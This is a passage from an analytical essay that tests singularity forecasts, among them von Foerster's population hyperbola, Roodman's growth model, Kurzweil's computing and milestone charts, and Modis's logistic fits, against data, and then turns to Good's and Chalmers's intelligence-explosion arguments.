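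The predicted and actual growth rates had diverged earlier. The formula implies average annual growth of 1.6% in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 2.4% in the 1980s, but the actual rates were 2.0%, 1.9% and 1.8%. In 1990 the forecast still looked good to anyone comparing totals, although the growth rates already showed that the acceleration had stopped. A total takes years to reflect a change in its growth rate, so growth rates are a better test of a forecast of acceleration.

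In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the paper described population growth correctly just as the pattern was ending. He says growth reached its all-time peak in the early 1960s, just after the paper came out.

### Why population growth slowed

Demographers call the cause the demographic transition, in which a society moves from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates usually fall first, so the population grows quickly until birth rates follow. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung, Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, told the Austrian news agency APA that the rapid growth of recent centuries came mainly from falling death rates, especially among children. Once few children die, reducing child deaths further adds little to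 growth, and further acceleration would need more and more births.

Biology limits how fast a population can grow. By 2020 the formula implied growth of about 14% a year. If about a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age, each of them would have needed to have a baby every 21 months to reach that rate, even if nobody died.

Instead, people chose to have fewer children. The average number of births per woman fell from 3.3 in 1990 to 2.3 in the United Nations' 2024 estimates, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*. The 1960 paper had called for a "peoplo-stat", a sort of thermostat for population, that would roughly halve the birth rate. It mentioned heavy taxes on families with more than two children as a possible method. IBTimes UK reports that the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, although nobody set up a worldwide peoplo-stat.

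Annual population growth has continued to slow, from 1.8% in about 1988 to 1.25% in 2005 and an average of 0.85% lately, according to Do the Math's *Watching Population Bomb*. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. In a newer paper, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick adjust the UN's figures for recent birth registrations and expect a peak of about nine billion around 2056, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. They estimate world fertility in 2026 at no more than 2.19 births per woman, just under the 2.20 needed to keep the population stable. They accept that a gap of 0.01 is within the measurement error, but they think the direction is clear.

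The economist Javier Birchenall argues that von Foerster's mathematics was sound but that he mistook a temporary pattern for a universal law. Birchenall warns against the same mistake in forecasts that extend today's falling birth rates for centuries, and in forecasts of AI. He says progress in AI can be real and important without being on course to accelerate forever. This warning is reasonable, but it applies to every trend, so it doesn't help identify which ones are about to end. That requires knowing what keeps each trend going.

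### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer worked out a more precise version of von Foerster's mechanism. An invention costs the same however many people use it. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use them all. Better technology then gets more food from the same land. In Kremer's model, for most of history, this extra food didn't make people richer for long, because the population grew until income per person fell back to the level at which people could only just replace themselves, as Thomas Malthus had argued. The larger population then produced inventions faster.

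Kremer writes income per person as A × p^(α−1), where A is the level of technology, p is population, and 1 − α is landowners' share of income. If income per person stays fixed, population must be proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If landowners receive one third of income, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Kremer also assumes that technology grows at the rate g × p, where g is the research productivity of one person. Population therefore grows at the rate g × p/(1 − α), which is proportional to its size, as in von Foerster's equation with k = 1.

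Kremer's theory applies to everyone who can share ideas, not to individual countries, so a populous country can be poor or uninventive without contradicting it. Kremer argues that Belgium is richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) because it is better at using technology, most of which other people invented. To test the theory, he compared societies that had no technological contact with each other, and found that those with larger populations at the start had faster growth in both technology and population. There are only a handful of such societies, but the comparison is still valuable because it tests the mechanism without relying on the shape of one curve.

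We can also test the curve directly by dividing the growth rate by the population. If the growth rate is proportional to population, the result should be about the same in every period. The table shows this ratio for some of Kremer's data, with today's figures added. Each growth rate is the average up to the next date in his full series.

| Starting date | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth per billion people |
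|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034% | 6.7% |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.069% | 9.9% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 2.8% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.71% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.64% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.51% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41% |
| 2020s | 8,200 | 0.85% | 0.10% |

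Von Foerster's formula implies a value of about 0.53% in the last column. From 1000 to the 1960s, the values in the table stay fairly close to that while the population grows elevenfold. The table leaves out periods of disaster, such as the Black Death, which don't fit. The fit is still good, and Ediev thinks it may reflect a real feedback between population and knowledge. Before 1000, the values vary thirtyfold. Since the 1960s, they have fallen to less than a sixth of what they were.

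The simple model can't explain that fall, but Kremer's more general version can. In it, population takes time to catch up with technology, so the feedback that speeds up growth also gradually makes people richer. If richer people have fewer children, as they do at high incomes, population growth eventually declines.

In his blog post *1960*, Scott Alexander (2019) called 1960 the year the singularity was cancelled. In his account, extra output used to lead to extra people, some of whom became researchers, and this loop stopped when extra output no longer led to more people. He suggests that AI may restart the loop by turning money directly into researchers.

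*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* makes a similar argument using growth models. In those it finds most plausible, ideas get harder to find, so even steady exponential growth needs an exponentially growing number of researchers. Such models can explain why the growth rate hasn't risen since 1880. They also predict faster-than-exponential growth if more output again leads to more researchers. It is therefore consistent to think that the growth rate will stay flat without AI and could rise with it. But the forecast then depends on whether AI can do the work of researchers, which population data can't show.

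### Later fits

Many others have fitted curves to the long history of growth. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, used the same family of equations as von Foerster, along with economic historian Brad De Long's estimates of world output over the last million years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, comments that papers of this type tend to describe their methods imprecisely and don't seem to produce standard errors, so it is hard to know how much to trust the dates they give.

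The economist Robin Hanson (2000) instead modelled world output over two million years as the sum of several exponential curves, each with its own constant doubling time. The faster curves were present from the beginning but started so small that they took a very long time to matter. The hunting economy gave way to farming and then to industry as each faster curve overtook the slower one. Hanson then asked what the next curve would look like if the pattern continued.

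In Kremer's data, the human population of a million years ago was doubling about every 230,000 years, and early farmers in 3000 BC were doubling about every 1,050 years. World output took about 19 years to double after 2000. Growth became about 220 times faster in the first transition and about 55 times faster in the second. Another speed-up in that range would cut the doubling time to roughly one to four months. Roodman reports that Hanson's own analysis suggests a doubling time measured in days. Either result would be a singularity in the ordinary sense that human affairs would change beyond recognition, but both rest on only two past transitions.

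A finite sum of exponentials never reaches infinity in finite time, so a mathematical singularity would require an endless series of new growth modes. For example, if each mode lasted a fiftieth as long as the one before, infinitely many of them would fit into a finite time. Hanson's data do not show that the series is endless.

The demographer Ronald Lee's 1988 model, which Kremer adapted, also produces ever faster growth without a singularity. Its solutions are double exponentials, in which the logarithm of the population grows exponentially. A double exponential can look like a hyperbola for a long stretch of history, but only the hyperbola becomes infinite at a particular date.

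David Roodman made the most careful attempt to fit such a curve when he was at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In his equation, the growth rate of world output depends on the level of output raised to a power B. The equation also includes random shocks, so a plague or a change in climate can delay later growth. Using data going back to 10,000 BC, he estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%.

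The shocks allow the model to produce histories in which output never explodes. Roodman hoped this would soften the usual conclusion, but it made almost no difference. When the model starts from output in 2019, the median date of the explosion is 2047, and the chance of no explosion is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That probability depends on the equation being correct and staying correct, which is the assumption most open to doubt.

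Roodman says that infinite output would break the laws of physics. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it has looked over the last two centuries. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse. When he lets economic activity use up natural resources in the model, an explosion can turn into an implosion. 2047 is therefore a poor forecast of the singularity, because the same instability could lead to collapse instead.

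### How much the ancient data can show

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who commented on drafts of Roodman's paper, has argued that our knowledge of ancient economies is too poor to tell a hyperbola from a few separate accelerations. The two imply different futures. On a hyperbola, growth keeps speeding up simply because the economy gets bigger. If farming and industry each sped up growth for their own reasons, growth can stay steady for a long time until something else speeds it up, and we can't predict when from the size of the economy.

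The sources of the data support his objection. Kremer's series has only three entries before 10,000 BC. The output figures are weaker still, because nobody recorded world output in 5000 BC. As Hanson explains, De Long noticed that population growth rose with income per person between about 1850 and 1950, and used that relationship to estimate missing incomes from earlier population growth. A curve fitted to De Long's output series is therefore partly fitted to population, so the two fits shouldn't count as independent evidence.

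Taken at face value, some of the ancient data fit the separate accelerations better. Between 4000 BC and AD 1, the population in Kremer's table grew about 24-fold, from 7 million to 170 million. If the growth rate were proportional to population, it should also have risen about 24-fold. Instead, it started at 0.069% a year, rose temporarily to about 0.14%, and ended at 0.056%. This is close to what we would expect from a farming economy with a roughly constant growth rate. But errors in these estimates could easily produce or hide a trend, so the data are weak evidence for either explanation.

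In partial reply, Roodman plots output against the years left until 2050, using logarithmic scales for both. A straight line fits so well that the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like gentle waves. He also points out that the hyperbola has a simple theory behind it, in which more people and capital lead to more ideas, and those ideas make people and capital more productive. The theory does make the hyperbola more plausible than a curve chosen only for its fit. The chart adds less support, because its horizontal axis gives the two centuries from 1820 to 2020 as much room as the fifteen centuries before them, and because plotting the data this way already assumes an end date near 2050.

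### Signs in the modern economy

Data from recent decades are much better than earlier data, and they show little acceleration. In the 2010s, the Yale economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for whether an economic singularity was approaching. The tests depend on how easily computing can replace the other goods and services people buy and the other inputs firms use.

On the demand side, Nordhaus looked at the share of spending that goes to information goods, whose prices fall quickly. Suppose half the economy grows at 10% a year and half at 1%, so total growth is 5.5%. If people shift their spending to the fast-growing part until it makes up 90% of the economy, total growth rises to 9.1%. If they instead spend most of what they save from falling prices on haircuts and housing, and the fast-growing part shrinks to 10%, total growth falls to 1.9%. Nordhaus didn't find the shift toward fast-growing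 goods that a singularity requires.

The remaining tests concern firms. If computers and software can readily replace workers, productivity growth should speed up, but it had been slowing. The share of income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers should rise towards 100%, and it had risen, but slowly. The stock of capital should grow faster and faster relative to output, but it had not. Computers and software should make up a growing share of that capital, and they did. The prices of capital goods should fall at an increasing rate, and wages should rise at an increasing rate because each worker has more and more equipment, but neither was happening. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, since even the two trends consistent with it would need many decades to produce it.

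Nordhaus tests for a gradual approach to a singularity, in which computing takes over more and more of the economy. His tests would give less warning of a sudden change, such as AI going from assisting researchers to replacing them within a few years. His results also predate today's AI systems, so they describe the economy before the period that most current forecasts cover.

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argues that growth in rich countries has passed its peak. In his account, electricity, running water and the internal combustion engine changed American life between 1870 and 1970 in ways that can't be repeated. Productivity has grown more slowly since then, except for about a decade after the mid-1990s, when firms adopted computers and the internet. If Gordon is right, the size of an economy doesn't determine how fast it grows, because the American economy was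 far larger in 2010 than in 1950 but its productivity grew more slowly.

Roodman argues that economists have no good theory of why growth should be steady. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, while population growth there fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Standard models produce steady growth only when the modeller assumes it. He concludes that two centuries of steadiness might be a temporary departure from a much longer acceleration. That is possible, but he admits that his model does not easily reproduce the stable growth of recent decades.

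We can check Roodman's curve well before 2047. Without the random shocks, a hyperbola with B = 0.55 that ends in 2047 implies that world output grows at 1/(0.55 × years left). That is about 6.5% for 2019, nearly 9% for 2026 and 17% for 2036. World output has recently grown at roughly 3% a year, already well below the curve's rate. Growth could still catch up, and *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the full model gives a 50% chance of growth of at least 30% a year by 2043. But if growth is still about 3% in 2036, the curve will have failed as von Foerster's did, because the growth rate stopped rising long before the predicted date.

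## Extrapolating computing power and historical milestones

World economic growth has barely accelerated in recent decades, but computing has become vastly cheaper. Ray Kurzweil based his forecast of a singularity in 2045 on that trend and on the shrinking gaps between major events in the history of life and technology. The two trends need separate tests because computer prices and speeds are on record, while the choice of which events count as major is a matter of judgment.

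### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) argues that evolution and technology both speed themselves up, because each stage produces better tools for building the next. For instance, engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Spending adds a second feedback loop, because people spend more on developing a technology as it becomes more cost-effective.

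Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve and eventually stops improving, but he claims that a new one takes over when the old one nears its limit. He counts five in computing so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought in 49 machines from across the twentieth century, and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, when three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, would replace flat chips.

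This is good evidence that engineers have found a successor four times, but weaker evidence for a law, because nothing in the argument guarantees a fifth. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objects that a chain of S-curves can itself follow a larger S-curve. Kurzweil replies that the physical limits of computation are too far off to matter this century. That shows there is room for more growth, but not that engineers will find each successor in time.

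Kurzweil also claims that the rate of "paradigm shifts" in technology as a whole doubles every decade. Ten doublings multiply the rate by 1,024, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly a thousand times as much change as the twentieth. He expresses this change in years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, but nobody knows how to measure that unit.

### How Kurzweil reaches 2045

The calculation uses only computing power. The table follows a reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, with some figures from the Q&A Kurzweil published to accompany *The Singularity Is Near*. The 10³⁵ is the product of the figures above it.

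| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁶ by 2020, 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s | Extrapolated from measured prices |
| Calculations per second in one brain | 10¹⁶ | Estimated |
| Calculations per second in all human brains | 10²⁶ | The brain estimate times 10 billion people |
| World spending on computing | $10¹² a year by 2030, up from $10¹¹ | Assumed |
| New computing power built each year by the mid-2040s | 10³⁵ calculations per second | Spending times computation per dollar |
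| Ratio of new computing power to all human brains | 10⁹ | Division |
| A ratio of 10⁹ marks the singularity | – | Assumed |

Kurzweil's date depends far less on his estimate of the brain's computing power, which seems like his weakest number, than on how quickly computing power doubles. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. If that is a thousand times too low, reaching the correct figure takes ten more doublings, which delays the date by ten years if computing power per dollar doubles every year. Getting from 10¹⁶ in 2020 to 10²⁶ in 2045 takes 33 doublings in 25 years, or one every nine months. With a constant doubling time of one year, it would take until 2053. Kurzweil's date is therefore right only if the doubling time keeps shrinking, as he thinks it did during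 the twentieth century.

The last row of the table isn't based on a measurement. By Kurzweil's figures, the world would be building as much computing power each year as all human brains have by the early 2030s. He says this wouldn't yet change human life profoundly enough to count as the singularity. AI Impacts points out that he doesn't explain why the threshold should be a billion times more. The number seems to come from the budget, since a trillion dollars is a billion lots of $1,000, and by the mid-2040s each lot would buy as much computing power as all human brains have. If the world spent ten times as much, the ratio would be ten billion.

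AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil compares the computers built in one year with all living brains, when he should count all the computers in use. The error is small if computers last only a few years. The publisher's description of Kurzweil's 2024 book keeps the 2045 date but changes the forecast to people connecting their brains to AI and enhancing their intelligence "a millionfold" by then.

### Computing since the forecast

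Moore's law has slowed but not stopped. Modis recalls that in 1965 Gordon Moore described a doubling every year, which he revised to every two years in 1975. Nvidia's largest graphics chip had 7.1 billion transistors in 2012 and 80 billion in 2022, doubling about every 2.9 years. In 2024 the company reached 208 billion by joining two chips in one package. Manufacturers also stack memory in layers, so computing has begun to use the third dimension, but carbon nanotubes have not replaced silicon.

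Moore himself doubted that his trend could support a singularity. According to *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth*, he said in 2005 that the trend would not hold indefinitely because of "the nature of exponentials", and in 2008 he called the singularity unlikely.

Kurzweil's argument depends more on the price of computing than on transistor counts, and that price has fallen more slowly than he expected. Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that the calculations per second a dollar buys in a graphics processor had doubled about every two and a half years since 2006. Nvidia's RTX 5090, launched in January 2025 at $1,999, does about 10¹⁴ calculations per second at the standard 32-bit precision, so $1,000 buys about 5 × 10¹³, roughly 1/200 of what Kurzweil forecast for 2020. At the very low precision that suffices for some AI work, and counting calculations that the chip can skip, $1,000 buys about a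 sixth of his forecast.

Reaching 10²⁶ from the 32-bit figure takes 41 more doublings. That would happen in about 2066 at one doubling a year, or in the 2120s at one every two and a half years. Starting from the low-precision figure takes about five fewer doublings, which makes both dates earlier. These dates show how much of the precision in "2045" came from the assumed doubling time, but none of them is a good forecast of the singularity.

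The computing power used for AI has grown much faster than these prices suggest, because companies have bought more chips. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train the largest models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Kurzweil's calculation allows for rising budgets, so the extra spending partly makes up for the slower fall in prices. But budgets will reach a limit sooner than prices will. If a company spent $1 billion on training a model and doubled the amount every year, it would need more than the output of the world economy in about 17 years.

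### From computation to intelligence

Kurzweil has never claimed that hardware is enough. In 2001 he called it "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and said that the software of intelligence was also critical. Extra speed can stop helping altogether, as in the earlier example of tic-tac-toe, and even where it does help, the gain can be small. Suppose a program plays a game like chess by checking every possible sequence of moves, with 30 legal moves at each turn. Looking one turn further takes 30 times as much computation, so a billion times as much lets it look only six turns further. The standard method of ignoring hopeless moves at best doubles that.

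Kurzweil expected the software to come from copying the brain. He argued that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, that databases of scans were growing as fast, and that working models of brain regions followed closely behind. He concluded that scientists would have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts observes that this argument lacks a comparison of how fast software and hardware progress, so it doesn't show that the software would be ready in time. More detailed scans also don't necessarily give scientists a proportionally better understanding of the brain.

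Developers built today's leading AI systems differently, by training artificial neural networks on huge amounts of text and other data. This counts against Kurzweil's account of where the software would come from, though it supports his broader view that cheap computation would make powerful AI possible, since nobody could have afforded to train these systems on the computers of 2001. But their abilities also depend on training methods and data, which the price of a calculation doesn't measure.

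### The milestone chart

The second body of evidence is a chart in Kurzweil (2005), *The Singularity Is Near*. For each event from the origin of life to the personal computer, it plots how long ago the event happened against the time until the next one. Complex cells appeared two billion years after the first life, and the World Wide Web appeared 14 years after the personal computer. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall close to a straight line.

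The line on the chart means that the gap between each event and the next is roughly a fixed fraction of the earlier event's age. If the fraction is a half, events happened 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on, with infinitely many before the present. In calendar time this pattern is hyperbolic, not exponential as Kurzweil describes it, and the rate of events becomes infinite at the date from which the chart counts back.

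Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, mainly objects that somebody drawing Kurzweil's chart in 1800 would have found a singularity in 1800 (*The Singularity Is Always Near*, The Technium). The blogger Kevin Drum had already extended Kurzweil's line, which stopped about 30 years before the present, and found that it implied major inventions about a week apart by the summer of 2005 (*the singularity*, Washington Monthly, 2005).

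The design of the chart explains much of this. Every event on the list has already happened, so the gap between an event and the next one can't be longer than the event's age. If the list also includes something recent, the gaps have to become short near the date the chart was drawn. But Kelly overstates the point if he means that the crowding of events is only an effect of the axes. A series that converges on 2045 should look more regular when we measure time back from 2045 than when we measure it from other dates.

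We can check this with the later milestones in a list that Modis compiled. For each assumed end date, the table shows what percentage of the time from one milestone to that date was left when the next milestone arrived. If the series converges steadily on a date, the percentages in that date's column should be about equal.

| Step between milestones | End in 2000 | End in 2045 | End in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
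| Greek democracy (438 BC) to zero and decimals (AD 560) | 59% | 60% | 61% |
| Zero and decimals to the printing press (1461) | 37% | 39% | 41% |
| Printing press to the steam engine (1777) | 41% | 46% | 51% |
| Steam engine to modern physics (1900) | 45% | 54% | 62% |
| Modern physics to DNA and the transistor (1950) | 50% | 66% | 75% |
| DNA and the transistor to the internet (1995) | 10% | 53% | 70% |

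The year 2000 fits badly because of the last step. The column for 2045 is a little more even than the one for 2100, but each of Modis's dates is an average over a cluster of events, and moving a few dates by a decade or two could make the 2100 column the more even one. The average percentage in each column puts the next milestone in about 2019 if the series ends in 2045, and in about 2037 if it ends in 2100. So the gaps shrink whichever end date we choose, but we can't determine from the chart when they reach zero.

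### Who chose the events?

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber found a similar pattern in his essay *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007). He placed major events at ever shorter distances from a point around 2040, measured in lifetimes of about 80 years. Writing and the first high civilizations come 64 lifetimes before that point, and printing in China 16. He allowed each date an error of about 10%. In the earlier *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he had asked whether the apparent pattern might be "just a by-product" of how people remember the past.

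He suggests that people and history books give equal space to exponentially longer periods as they go further back. Suppose one equally important event has happened every year for a thousand years, and a historian with little space picks those from 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 years ago. The gaps between the chosen events halve toward the present, and the events form a perfectly straight line on the chart, although nothing has sped up. Modis raised the same worry after somebody told him that Facebook was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone will remember Facebook in a thousand years.

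The biologist PZ Myers objected to the choice of biological events in Kurzweil's chart, which include the first mammals, the first primates and several further steps towards humans. Myers pointed out that a biologist could find similar divisions in the ancestry of cows, so the first few billion years of the chart would look much the same for them. This is a strong objection to the biological part of the chart but a weaker one to the rest, because farming, writing and printing changed life for reasons that don't depend on our position in a family tree.

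Kurzweil replied in the book by plotting fifteen lists of key events, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The events and dates vary, but the trend is the same. This answers the suspicion that he had picked events to suit his theory, but not Schmidhuber's objection, because combining lists removes errors that differ between authors and keeps the ones they share. The authors were all modern humans, so they may all have remembered recent events better and treated our ancestors as the main line of evolution.

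The fifteen lists were also not all independent. Modis, who supplied much of the data, says that only twelve were. He had added the dates to one of the others and based another on his own guesses, and the twelve had influenced both. Some entries came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. A better test would use lists written long ago. If historians writing in 1800 also found major events becoming more frequent towards 1800, memory would explain a good part of the pattern.

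These objections make the chart a poor measure of acceleration, but they don't show that the pace of change has been constant. Population growth did speed up between the Stone Age and the 1960s, and the evidence for that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of events.

### Counting innovations instead

In 2005 Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US naval weapons laboratory, used a much longer list and reached the opposite conclusion. He took more than 7,000 innovations from a history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. Innovation per person peaked in 1873 and then declined. He also found that patents granted to US residents had peaked per capita in 1915.

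Kurzweil dismissed the list as arbitrary, a criticism others had made of his own chart. The futurist John Smart argued that a growing share of innovation takes place inside machines and systems, where historians don't notice it. Patent counts are also flawed, because they depend on the law and company strategy, and a patent on the transistor counts the same as one on a new bottle cap.

Huebner also divides by population, so his figures measure innovation per person, while a singularity is a claim about the total pace of change. If the number of innovations per year doubles while the population triples, innovation per person falls by a third, but society still has to adapt to twice as many new things each year. Huebner's figures could show that each person has become less inventive, as we would expect if ideas get harder to find, but they can't rule out a rising total.

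### Exponential or logistic?

Modis accepts that milestones have come closer together, but he argues that natural growth always turns out to be logistic, even when it looks exponential at first. The table uses his figures to show when the logistic and exponential curves diverge.

| How far the logistic has risen towards its ceiling | How much higher the exponential is | Growth still to come |
|---|---|---|
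| 10% | 11% | 10-fold |
| 13% | 15% | 7.7-fold |
| 25% | 33% | 4-fold |
| 50% | 100% | 2-fold |

With measurements accurate to within 10%, an observer couldn't tell the two curves apart until the quantity had reached about a tenth of its ceiling. Modis thinks most people would see the difference at 13%. He concludes that any trend that still looks exponential, yet already seriously affects society, will grow by a factor of roughly 7 to 14 before it stops, which would be far too little for a singularity.

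The first half of his argument is sound, since nothing physical grows exponentially forever. The second half depends on knowing where the ceiling is, and his own chapter shows how hard that is. A logistic curve he fitted to world population between 1900 and 2009 stays below 10 billion, but when he used data from the year 0 to 2000, the ceiling was 1.75 trillion. He also thought the spread of the internet was nearly over, with users levelling off at 72% of the population in the US and reaching 33% outside the US and the European Union in about ten years. By the mid-2020s about two thirds of all people were online, though he had expected a further wave later. He expected the number of transistors on Intel's processors to double fewer than three more times after 2012, but the number on Nvidia's graphics chips had doubled about three and a half times by 2022.

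To apply the logistic curve to history, Modis grouped the events from his lists into 28 clusters, from the Big Bang to the internet. He assumed that every cluster was equally important, and defined importance as the change a cluster brought multiplied by the time until the next one. The change is therefore one divided by that time, in arbitrary units. The steam engine's cluster came 123 years before the next, so its change is 0.008. DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy came 45 years before the internet, so their change is 0.022.

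Modis fitted both curves to these scores. The logistic fit was slightly better, mainly because the exponential overshot the most recent point, and it put the peak of change around 1990. Since the curve is symmetrical, he also inferred that the universe has roughly another 15 billion years to run, which is a lot to conclude from 27 gaps between events. The two fits gave very different dates for the next five milestones:

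| Milestone | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

### The missing milestones after 2023

*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) claimed that the logistic curve had proved more accurate than the exponential. The exponential fit predicted five milestones on the scale of the internet or nuclear energy by 2021, and Modis saw none. The exponential fit has certainly failed, since it implied a new milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change within another year.

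But Kurzweil never forecast that, and his rule is milder. Suppose that in 1995 major shifts were arriving once every 14 years, like the gap between the personal computer and the web. If the rate then doubled every decade, about seven should have arrived by 2025. A supporter could try to reach seven by counting smartphones, gene editing, mRNA vaccines and several steps in AI, while a critic could accept only AI. Neither side wrote down in advance what would count, so the dispute has no clear answer.

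In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis changed his count, treating the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet. He deserves some credit for suggesting AI beforehand as a candidate for the 29th milestone, but it came ten years before his logistic date and 14 years after his exponential one. By his original formula, a gap of 28 years gives the internet a score of 0.036, about 60% higher than that of DNA and the transistor, so the pace of change didn't peak around 1990 on his own measure.

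Modis's new analysis covers only human history, using 14 milestones drawn from lists that include one by ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. He again finds that complexity is at its maximum and about to decline. The centre of the curve fell on the last of 28 milestones in his first analysis, and it falls at 13.75 in the new one, where AI is number 14. Kelly objected that Kurzweil's chart puts a singularity at whatever date somebody draws it. A similar objection seems to apply to Modis's method, which has twice put a peak, instead of a singularity, at about the latest milestone on the list.

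The AI measurements since 2023 don't clearly favour either curve. Epoch's index rose faster after 2024 and has since stayed close to a straight line, so it shows neither the levelling-off that Modis would predict nor continued acceleration. His new curve makes a testable prediction that the next milestone of comparable importance will come around 2050 to 2052. A milestone of that importance in the early 2030s would be strong evidence against the curve, provided that someone without a stake in the argument decides what qualifies.

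## Whether self-improvement makes an explosion inevitable

Past trends in computing can't show that progress will keep speeding up, because nobody knows how long their causes will last. I. J. Good's argument doesn't depend on a trend, but he goes too far in saying that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because the argument needs a premise he didn't state.

### The missing premise

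Machines could go on designing better machines forever without becoming much more intelligent than the engineers who built the first one. Suppose engineers build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can design a better machine than they could, and since they designed it, it can design a better machine than itself. The new machine should be able to do the same, and so on. But if the first machine is 10% more intelligent than the engineers, the second is 5% more intelligent than the first, and the gains keep halving, then no machine in the series will ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the engineers.

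Good had to assume that the gains don't shrink like this, that each machine arrives reasonably soon after the last, and that someone or something keeps building them. These assumptions may be true, but they don't follow from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

### Chalmers's argument

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's sentence into an argument with explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

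| Premise | Chalmers's support | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| There will be AI within centuries | The brain is a machine, so engineers could simulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without any foresight. | The brain isn't a machine, or evolution needed extraordinary luck. |
| AI+ will follow within decades | Developers will probably create AI by a method that they can extend, such as machine learning. | Human intelligence is near a limit, or near the limit of what humans can create. |
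| AI++ will follow within decades of AI+ | More intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. | The gains shrink, or intelligence and design ability come apart. |

The second premise depends on whether the method used to create human-level intelligence can be extended to create greater intelligence. Having children already creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce superhuman children. Brain simulation has the same problem, because even a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Chalmers thinks such a copy would still help researchers find a method they could extend.

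The third premise states an assumption that Good left out, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. The thesis therefore only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++.

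Chalmers also shows that the argument does not need a general notion of intelligence. It needs some ability, such as programming, that helps a system create successors with more of that ability, and other abilities we care about must increase along with it. This avoids one of the problems with measuring intelligence, but the argument still depends on the scale used. Chalmers admits that an argument that works on one scale will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first.

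His direct evidence for proportionality is thin. He suggested that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". He thought that denying proportionality was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument, and in his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on the paper, he expressed mild disappointment that none had concentrated on proportionality.

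All of Chalmers's premises hold only "absent defeaters". He defines a defeater as something that stops intelligent systems from using an ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war would count, and so would a decision to stop. Shrinking gains would not count, because then the ability itself would be missing, and Chalmers would be wrong. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the technology think tank IEET after hearing Chalmers speak, read the term more broadly, as anything that might get in the way, which would make the argument trivial.

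Chalmers considers a lack of motivation the most likely defeater. People might decide against building AI+, or AI+ systems might see no benefit in creating successors. His conclusion is therefore weaker than Good's. Prinz (2013), one of the commentators, describes it as the view that AI++ is likely but "not quite inevitable".

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

The most detailed attack on proportionality is *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) by David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may come close to the human level. But he denies that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to exceed human intelligence by orders of magnitude.

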